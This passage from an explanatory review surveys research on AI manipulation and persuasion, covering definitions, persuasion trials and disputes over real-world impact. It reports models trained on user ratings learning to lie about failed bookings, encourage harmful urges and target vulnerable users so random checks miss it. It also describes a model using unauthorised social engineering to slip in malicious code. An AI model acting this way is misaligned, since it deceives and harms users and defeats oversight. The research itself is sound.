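The list joins rival philosophical accounts with an "or", so both guilt trips and lies can qualify. The benefit condition is meant to exclude random errors. Developers can often define an AI system's benefit as a higher reward or a lower error score on its training objective. If the chatbot in the third case earns more thumbs-up ratings by hiding bad news, the false beliefs it creates count as manipulation without anyone having to establish intent.

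Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition may be too broad. It covers the smoking pictures, and perhaps also sad stories and jokes that mislead the listener until the punchline. They prefer to know about such behaviour even when it benefits people. This is sensible for a first screening, but less so for a rule forbidding everything that meets the definition.

The benefit condition has problems too. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model may manipulate because it imitates manipulative text from the internet, so examining its objective alone may not reveal the cause. Benefit is also unclear when the goal comes from a system prompt. When a bank's chatbot sells a fund, the bank benefits, but the chatbot usually earns no reward because its training is already over.

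Instead of offering a single definition, Carroll and colleagues ask how someone might measure each of their four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would improve its score in training. Researchers can check for this by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and looking for a path from the system's outputs, through a change in the user, to its reward. But an incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. Removing the incentive doesn't always make sense either, because some systems are supposed to change what people believe, such as a program that chooses maths exercises to change what pupils believe about maths.

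They use a functional definition of intent that does not depend on consciousness. A system intends a behaviour if researchers can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. One proposed check is to alter the consequences of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. For example, a tester could tell the bank's chatbot that the bank now prefers the stable fund. If the compliments and warnings all switch to favouring that fund, the chatbot is choosing them to make the sale. This test would not show what goes on inside the model, but it would help to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident.

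Covertness looks easier to measure because researchers can ask people whether they noticed the influence, but people may misunderstand how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Janice's case fits none of these categories well, because she resents the guilt and gives in to it, but her father has not forced her to do anything.

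Judging whether a system has caused harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A news recommender might be compared with random articles, the newest articles or a rival's selection, and each comparison could give a different answer. People will also disagree about whether a given change in someone's politics is harmful.

Carroll and colleagues see problems with both requiring intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. There is no accepted method for measuring intent in AI systems. But if intent isn't required, a system whose random action during training happens to influence someone covertly and harmfully counts as a manipulator, even if it never repeats the behaviour.

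### Training on user approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built a version of the third case. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies. The researchers never told it to manipulate anyone. They trained it to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up and less of what earned a thumbs-down, then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

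They chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

- **Therapy.** Users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The user asked for a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which the user could not see. The model learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling.
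- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good time at first and gave better ratings.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In a further therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and treated nearly everyone else properly, so a tester who sampled conversations at random would mostly see good advice.

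The safeguards had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but the booking assistant switched from lying to steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed little or no change after the harmful training.

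Williams and colleagues also had the therapy model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it quite often showed a willingness to deceive users for their own good. This may not show intent, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer. The researchers suggest that training had taught the model to rationalise whatever behaviour earned a reward. Kenton and colleagues' definition can classify the lie about the booking without settling whether the model intended to deceive, because the user has a false belief and the resulting thumbs-up benefits the system.

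The experiment shows that ratings can teach a model to manipulate without being instructed to, but not how often this happens in real products. No real people took part, the researchers designed the situations to reward bad behaviour, and they describe the advice set-up as unrealistic. They also found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which involved human evaluators, and the later *Machine Bullshit* report effects of human feedback that are consistent with this result.

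### Google DeepMind's test

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind have made one of the most thorough attempts to turn a definition of manipulation into a measurement. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Their proxy for process harm was how often the model used manipulative techniques, and their proxy for outcome harm was how many people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

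Each study had the same steps:

1. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance studies, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one.
2. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. Two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and the third read information cards.
3. Participants gave their opinion again.
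4. They chose whether to act on it. In the policy studies they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign. In the finance studies they could ask to see an adviser and invest bonus money, and in the health studies they could consult an adviser and pay for a trial of a food supplement.
5. The researchers explained what had really happened, including that the campaigns, funds and supplements were invented.

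Both versions of the model had the hidden goal of winning the participant over to one side. The system prompt for the "explicit" group also included instructions to use manipulative techniques, while the prompt for the "non-explicit" group included instructions not to deceive. The cards were also one-sided.

The researchers counted two kinds of belief change. A belief "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side the model or cards favoured. It was "strengthened" if it moved at least half the remaining distance towards the end it already leaned to. For example, someone who opposed a policy with a score of 40 would have to finish at 20 or lower for their belief to count as strengthened.

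They report results as odds ratios. Suppose 100 customers talk to the bank's chatbot and 50 choose the risky fund, while another 100 read a leaflet and 20 choose it. The odds are 50 to 50, or 1, in the first group and 20 to 80, or 0.25, in the second, so the odds ratio is 1 divided by 0.25, which is 4. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the chatbot persuaded fewer customers than the leaflet. In this example, customers who talked to the chatbot were two and a half times as likely to choose the fund (50% compared with 20%), not four times as likely.

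The table gives the odds ratios for both AI groups compared with the cards, with the explicit group first. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46\* / 1.39\* | 4.76\* / 3.53\* | 1.04 / 0.73\* |
| Belief flipped | 2.10\* / 1.83\* | 3.44\* / 3.05\* | 1.42\* / 0.79 |
| Agreed to sign or consult | 1.34\* / 1.25\* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
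| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52\* / 1.38\* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model had its largest effects in finance. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 65% flipped in the explicit group and 62% in the non-explicit group, compared with 35% of those who read cards. The effects on behaviour were smaller than those on belief.

### Whether the techniques mattered

The manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of replies in the explicit group and 8.8% in the non-explicit group, but in nine of the twelve comparisons, the difference in outcomes between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative techniques does not necessarily make manipulation more successful, and that testers should measure technique use and success separately. If more techniques had reliably meant more success, counting them could have been an easy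 way to predict a model's effects before release.

The techniques may still have had some effect. Three comparisons showed a significant difference, and the explicit group changed more in all of them. These were for strengthened beliefs in finance and both kinds of belief change in health. The explicit group's odds ratio was also higher in eleven of the twelve comparisons and equal in the other. The twelve results are not independent, because the same people contributed to several outcomes, but they are consistent with a modest benefit from the explicit prompt. Some of that benefit could have come from deception, which only the non-explicit prompt forbade.

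The researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, where none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI groups. The study therefore can't show whether the explicit prompt's advantage in finance and health was accompanied by more frequent use of the techniques.

Individual techniques had mixed results. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations are weak, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests they ran. The model may also have appealed to fear or guilt because people were already resisting, rather than causing the resistance by doing so.

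The counts depend on what the researchers counted as manipulation. They looked for eight techniques, and their definition of an appeal to guilt does not require the guilt to be excessive or undeserved. Mike's guilt trip would count, but so might a fair reminder that someone had broken a promise. The list does not include charm or agreeing with users to win their approval. The therapy model that Williams and colleagues trained could encourage someone to take drugs without using any of the eight techniques.

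A language model did the counting. It was right on 94.8% of clear examples labelled by experts, but it agreed with two human raters on only 57.3% of difficult examples. Experts who reviewed a small sample agreed more with the model than with the lay raters, but even their agreement with the model was weak.

### What the comparison with cards shows

In the policy and finance results, conversations with this model when it had a hidden goal generally changed beliefs more than a set of one-sided cards did. The results do not show how much of the difference came from manipulation. A chatbot can answer questions, adapt to objections and hold someone's attention for longer, so it might do better than cards even if it argued honestly. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details of the investment task. A third group talking to a neutral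 or openly one-sided chatbot would have separated some of these explanations.

The result also depends on how persuasive the cards were. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, changed more minds than the cards in the other two domains. That would make the model look weaker in health even if it had worked equally well in all three. But the model may also have been worse at the health task. Participants in the non-explicit health group found it repetitive and rated it 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy. The researchers suspect that its built-in safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its prompt.

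Differences between countries are hard to interpret for a similar reason. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit money or agree to sign or consult in the policy and health studies, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons pooled the chatbot and card groups, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or try supplements. The differences justify testing in more than one country, but they don't show that any country is more vulnerable to AI.

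Belief change is also only a stand-in for harm. The researchers could not ethically cause real harm, so they assigned the model to promote either option, and someone it talked into the safer fund counts the same as someone it talked into the risky one. However, many participants do not seem to have recognised the influence. They rated the model's balance and objectivity above the middle of the scale in finance and policy, even though it was arguing for one side.

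### A harmful goal with and without a list of tactics

A smaller experiment used the neutral chatbot that Google DeepMind's study lacked. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either money or emotional problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that might not exist, one that exceeded the buyer's budget and needs, and one with a low initial price but continuing fees.

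Participants rated the options, talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, then rated the options again. The neutral version tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of promoting one of the harmful options. Its prompt offered 100 points for success, 50 if the person chose another harmful option and none if they chose the good one. The third had the same goal and points, plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

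| Version of the chatbot | Shifted to a harmful option: money | Shifted to a harmful option: emotions | Shifted to the good option: money | Shifted to the good option: emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for money: 35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the hidden goal alone.)

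The goal made a large difference to these shifts, but the list added nothing measurable. Because the comparison was with a neutral chatbot, merely talking to an AI can't explain the goal's effect, an explanation that Google DeepMind's evidence doesn't rule out. The version with the list had a larger effect on how people rated the options in money decisions than the version without it, but a smaller effect in emotional decisions. With about 39 people in each of the six groups, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the tactics.

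The experiment also doesn't show that manipulative technique is unimportant, because it compares two manipulative prompts rather than manipulation with honest argument for a bad option. The version without the list of tactics was still instructed to work out the user's beliefs and emotions and to consider vulnerabilities linked to their personality, which the researchers had measured beforehand and given to all three versions. GPT-4o may already have known enough tactics to do without a list. Sabour and colleagues report which tactics the version with the list used, but not which ones the version without it used.

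The third version's most common tactics were pleasant ones. "Pleasure induction", as the researchers call it, accounted for 45.8% of its responses about emotional problems and 29.8% of those about money, while guilt trips made up 5.1% and 2.4%. Fabricated information was also rare, at 1.9% and 3.9%. A test for only lies, fear and guilt would have missed much of what this chatbot was doing.

Most participants found all three versions helpful. In the money decisions, 28.9% of those who talked to the version with both the hidden goal and the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose version had only the hidden goal and none of those who talked to the neutral version. The groups were small and the researchers did not ask about motives directly, but the list may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it work better.

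## Measuring how far AI changes people's beliefs and actions

Many researchers directly measure how much a conversation changes someone's mind, because counting manipulative techniques doesn't show this. In their experiments, recent models persuade people better than human experts do. It is much less clear how far the results apply outside the experiments, where people aren't paid to listen.

### The basic experiment

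Suppose researchers want to know how well the bank's chatbot sells the risky fund. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Each participant rates the fund from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which talks to the chatbot about the fund, or a control group, which talks to it about something unrelated, such as cooking.
3. Everyone rates the fund again.
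4. The researchers compare the change in the two groups.

If the average rating rises from 40 to 55 in the treatment group and from 40 to 43 in the control group, the estimated effect is 15 − 3 = 12 points. Researchers need the control group because ratings also change for other reasons. For example, share prices might rise during the study, or people might think harder about the question the second time. Random assignment makes such changes about equally likely in both groups, so the subtraction removes them. It does not remove the bias from people telling researchers what they seem to want to hear, because the temptation to do so is probably stronger in the treatment group.

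Researchers often report the effect in percentage points, which can mean two things. On a scale from 0 to 100, a point is one hundredth of the scale. On a yes-or-no question, it is one hundredth of the people asked, so a rise in support from 30% to 42% is 12 percentage points. An average shift of 12 points on a scale could come from nearly everyone moving a little or a few people moving a long way, and it might not change anyone's answer to a yes-or-no question.

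To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants rated policies from 0 to 100 before and after the experimental treatment. Their average rating rose from 50.1 to 60.7, a rise of 10.7 points when calculated from the unrounded averages. The standard deviation beforehand was 25.7, so the effect was about 0.42 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 66% of the original answers.

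The second rating reflects everything that happened in the conversation, so researchers who want to know what persuaded people have to change one feature of the conversation at a time, as in the experiments that varied whether the model could lie.

*Just the Facts*, which removed the evidence from some conversations about conspiracy theories, also tested the effects of brevity and of disclosing persuasive intent. In one version, the researchers instructed the chatbot to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive. It used about half as many words as the standard version and a third fewer factual claims, but belief fell by 13.8 points, which was not detectably less than with the standard version. In another version, the researchers told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, and it worked about as well as the standard one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*,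 however, reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. The subject may explain the difference, since a warning could matter more when a chatbot is promoting a policy than when it is presenting evidence against a conspiracy theory.

### Rough parity with humans

Until 2025, most studies found that language models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined the experiments that compared the two directly. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093), which is consistent with no difference or a small one in either direction.

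The results behind that average varied considerably. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the analysis covered seven studies from 2023 to 2025, and that the results depended mostly on the model, the topic, and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message. But even conversations with a model don't always persuade people more than human material does. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, in which conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no such advantage.

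Newer models have been more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people and found that they persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### What makes a model persuasive

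*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of why some models persuade better than others. In three experiments, 76,977 people each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Simon puts the average effect at around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and reports that conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages, depending on the model.

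The researchers compared several ways to make a model more persuasive. Post-training aimed at persuasion, meaning further training after a model has learned to predict text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Changing the prompt raised it by up to 27%. These are relative increases, so a 51% increase would take a model that moved people by 8 points to about 12. Using larger models or tailoring messages to the individual had smaller effects.

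If extra training can make a small model much more persuasive, tests before release may underestimate how persuasive a determined user could make it, at least when the developer lets other people retrain the model. Testers also couldn't assume that the largest models are the most dangerous and concentrate on those, as they could if persuasiveness depended mainly on size.

In this study, the AI Security Institute checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that more persuasive techniques made models less accurate. The techniques worked by getting the models to use more information. Accuracy probably fell because a model pushed to produce many relevant facts runs out of true ones it can supply. The correlation between persuasiveness and inaccuracy doesn't establish this on its own, or show that the false claims persuaded people. They may have been a by-product of a strategy that would have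 worked with true claims.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against much stronger human persuaders than earlier studies had. Its four experiments, supported by the UK's AI Security Institute, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and professional canvassers. They could research the issues in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000.

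In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten positions on British policy, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Across the first two experiments, AI persuaders moved people 13.9 points further than the control conversations did. The debaters moved people 6.0 points less than the AI did.

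The researchers then gave some of the debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at important moments. The researchers also tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' message length and speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
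|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | less than 1 second | |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points smaller |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points smaller |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points smaller |

When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how much it can say in the time available rather than from choosing better words. Restricting it cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, with both ratings falling by nearly 12 points. Their sense of being understood fell by about 7 points.

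Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. This correlation is strong, but it is between group averages, and the experiment did not vary the number of claims separately from length and speed. *Just the Facts* gives some reason for caution, because cutting claims by a third had no detectable effect there. But that cut was much smaller than the one from 37 to 12, so the two results may be compatible.

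Confident wording does not explain the AI's advantage in this study, because the models used fewer words such as "definitely" than the human persuaders did. Such words had explained part of Claude's advantage over humans in the quiz experiment by Schoenegger, Liu and colleagues. In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

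The participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with a change of mind. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so two systems with similar persuasion scores could differ greatly in how well informed they leave people.

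In the third experiment, the models competed against 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers moved people 6.9 points further than the control conversations did, and the AI moved them 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. But the setting suited the AI, because the canvassers had to type, could not paste in prepared answers and could not start writing until the other person had replied. The canvassers might do better in person, or with people who already know them.

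### From opinions to donations

The fourth experiment measured charitable donations, because people can change an opinion without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI, a canvasser or, in the control group, an AI that discussed something else. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

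Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. An earlier version of the study put the ratio at nearly three. Most of the difference came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

This is better evidence than a rating, because people gave up something they could have kept. But the most anyone could lose was £1, which they had just received from the researchers. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the result may therefore not generalise to ordinary donations, and that the study overstates it. The experiment does show that the AI affected what people did as well as what they say in surveys, but it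 doesn't show that an AI could get three times as many people to set up a monthly payment.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the opinion experiments answered the same questions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new £1 decision after about four and a half months.

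Studies that checked sooner also found lasting effects. Scientific American describes a 2025 study of voters in which many participants still felt persuaded a month after talking to a chatbot about an election. Linch cites an experiment in which a conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, an effect that was still present two months later. The shorter wait may explain why these effects seem more durable. The subject may matter too, since people often hear new arguments about government policy, but few hear a second detailed rebuttal of a conspiracy theory they believe.

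### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In nearly all these experiments, someone asks people to discuss a particular subject with a persuader. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- **Covert persuasion.** A custom-built chatbot argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
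- **No persuasion.** The person used an unmodified chatbot.
- **Open persuasion.** The person used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the shifts would be about 0.9 and 9 points. The open conversation's effect is close to the average in the 2025 *Science* study, so the small covert effect is unlikely to be due to these participants being unusually hard to persuade.

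Kalla also gives the effects as changes on a yes-or-no question about the policy, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The ratio is larger than on the attitude scale, partly because of rounding and partly because the number of people who switch sides depends on how many started near the dividing line. If the three groups were roughly equal in size, each had about a thousand people, so an effect of 0.034 standard deviations is hard to tell from no effect.

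Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, so by their definition the covert chatbot was the manipulative one. It was much less persuasive than the open one, but this does not show that hiding an argument weakens it, because the groups also differed in how much argument they received. Everyone in the open conversation spent all of it on economic policy, whereas someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets might hardly ever mention the subject. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of hiding the argument and having to wait for a chance to make it. This combined effect is the right one for predicting how a slanted chatbot would influence its users, since a real one would also have to wait.

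Timing may also have contributed. The open conversation came last, when some of the covert arguments were already weeks old and their effects had had time to fade.

Kalla concludes that experiments with openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the risk to democracy, because users can choose not to have such conversations. This is reasonable for political opinions, but several routes of influence remain untested. The covert chatbot argued against a view the person already held, and people might be easier to influence on subjects they have never thought about. In the 2025 voter study that Scientific American describes, the largest shift concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, not a choice between presidential candidates. A bank's chatbot that favours one fund has a similar advantage, because many customers have no opinion about the funds until they ask, and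 they are asking about the products the bank wants to sell.

The experiment also can't show whether a chatbot could build trust through eight weeks of ordinary help and then exploit it. People in the open group had used a chatbot for eight weeks before their persuasive conversation, so familiarity might explain some of the 0.36. To test this, Kalla would have needed a fourth group that had the open conversation without the eight weeks of prior use.

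### The dispute over real-world effect

Simon and Tadepalli both accept that models persuade people in experiments, but doubt that this will give them much influence elsewhere. Simon thinks persuading people is easier than getting their attention, which experimenters pay for. Tadepalli adds that people who sign up for a study may not hold their views very strongly and that they trust the AI by default, whereas a political canvasser has to keep people from closing the door.

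The most useful evidence for this view comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026, when a few campaigns used AI chatbots to text with voters. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 who replied and 170 to 340 who stayed. Those who stayed may have received more persuasion than participants in a typical experiment, but the 98,300 who didn't reply received almost none.

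Tadepalli's other evidence from the election is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. The polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what Tadepalli would expect if the advertisements had won people over late in the campaign. But the experiments found large effects for conversations, and voters can't argue with an advertisement or ask it questions. Many other things also affect an election, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

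Evidence from foreign influence operations is also inconclusive. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above level 2 on a six-level scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These failures fit Simon's point about attention, but the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and successful ones may be harder to catch.

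Linch reaches a similar conclusion to Tadepalli's, but with more hesitation. His best guess is that current AI falls between a typical person and a typical professional in overall persuasive ability. He gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. But he thinks experiments may underestimate what models can do, because ethical rules prevent researchers from letting the models use every available method.

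Linch's main example is an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts that used GPT-4o, and these ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. The same model had ranked at about the 78th percentile when OpenAI paid contractors to rate similar arguments it had written. The Zurich accounts lied about who they were, with one posing as a trauma counsellor, and many people condemned the study as unethical. Linch argues that the unethical conduct makes the study more realistic, since anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would behave unethically too.

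The forum experiment shows that AI can persuade people who are not taking part in a paid study. But people on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, so the AI did not have to win their attention. The experiment therefore does little to weaken Simon's argument.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Tadepalli considers only direct communication of information and opinions, because that is what the experiments measure, and excludes cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. Linch includes building relationships, controlling attention and inventing new ideologies. An AI could therefore be better than professionals at persuasion as Tadepalli defines it but worse than them at most of what Linch includes.

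Another reply is that attention may not stay scarce. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a future AI could target a person's allies, constituents and social media as well as the person, and that people might be unable to avoid AI even if they tried. This would remove the obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli describe, because the AI would no longer need anyone to answer a text message. The argument concerns systems much more powerful and more deeply embedded than today's, so the midterm results neither support nor refute it.

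*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), takes a more cautious position. It lists real cases, including extremist groups that use AI to expand recruitment and state-linked groups that use it to build false identities and get jobs at Western companies. It adds that such cases don't show how effective the influence is. In one of AISI's own tests, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used unauthorised social engineering (tricks aimed at people instead of computers) to try to get the human maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code.

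### From a persuasion score to a risk

Both sides could be right if they are talking about different parts of the same calculation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* separates receiving a message from accepting it. A slightly longer version, which also allows for fading, is:

people reached × share who engage × share whose mind one conversation changes × share of those changes that last

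The experiments mostly measure the third factor. Simon and Tadepalli are mostly arguing about the second.

The table works through two examples with invented numbers. In the first, a campaign sends text messages from a very persuasive chatbot. In the second, a widely used assistant has a slight slant on the same issue.

| | Campaign chatbot | Slanted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
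| Share who engage with the topic | 2% | 30% |
| Minds changed per 100 conversations | 10 | 1 |
| Share of changes that last | 15% | 15% |
| Lasting changes of mind | 300 | 4,500 |

The campaign's chatbot is ten times as persuasive as the assistant and would do far better in an experiment, but the assistant changes fifteen times as many minds. Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the share of voters who reply to it would raise the number of minds it changes to 600. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 study that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is.

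Real figures can be hard to use in this formula. The third factor counts people who change sides, so an average shift of 10 points on an attitude scale can't be inserted directly. The factors may also depend on each other, since people who reply to a political chatbot could be easier or harder to persuade than those who ignore it. Kalla's figure for covert persuasion already combines the second and third factors, because the group included people regardless of what they chose to talk about. Multiplying it by the share who discuss the policy would adjust twice for people who don't discuss it.

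How long a persuasive effect has to last to matter depends on the decision it is meant to influence. A change of mind that fades after six months is of little use to someone trying to shift a country's culture, but it lasts long enough for a campaign that talks to voters the week before an election. A bank only needs a customer to stay convinced until the money has moved.

Cost also limits how many people a persuader can reach. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. That saving is useful to a campaign, but much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating a few thousand words might suggest.

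A high persuasion score is good evidence that a model can change people's minds when they give it their attention. The score doesn't predict how many minds the model will change after release, and a widely used system with a low score may still be unsafe. A model could also be more persuasive than its score suggests, because most experiments use a single conversation with someone the model has not interacted with before, and few let the model use every persuasive technique it is capable of.

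The calculation also doesn't measure how much harm each change of mind causes. An AI system trying to get a password needs to persuade only one employee. For this kind of risk, the average effect on thousands of volunteers matters less than how often the system succeeds with the most persuadable person with access, and how many people it can try before somebody notices.

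## Whether different persuasion tests measure the same thing

In 2026, researchers compared nine persuasion tests and found that a model's score on one only weakly predicted its scores on the others. Among the most capable models, it did not predict them at all. This makes persuasion less convenient as a general target.

### From refusal tests to randomised trials

Gausen lists five ways to evaluate an AI system's influence, roughly in order of cost.

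| Method | What testers do | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal test | Ask the model to influence someone in a way it should refuse | Whether the model complies | Whether its arguments would work, and whether it persuades people unasked |
| Simulated conversation | Have a second model play the target for several turns | When the model starts trying to influence the target, and on which topics | How a real person would respond |
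| Red teaming | Have experts try to make the model misbehave | Failures that a fixed list of questions would not reveal | How often ordinary users would meet those failures |
| Monitoring of real use | Analyse chat logs after release | What the model does with real users, and sometimes what they do next | What those users would have believed without the model |
| Randomised trial | Assign people at random to different systems or conditions | Effects on people's beliefs, feelings and actions | Influence too dangerous to try on volunteers |

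The first two are the most common because testers can automate and repeat them often. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (2026) reviews 30 fully automated methods from 27 papers. Gausen argues that such tests measure only the model's side of influence, which also depends on who the user is, how long they talk to the system and where they encounter it. An automated test of the bank's chatbot could show that it pushes the risky fund, but not how many customers would buy it.

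### Nine tests and fifteen models

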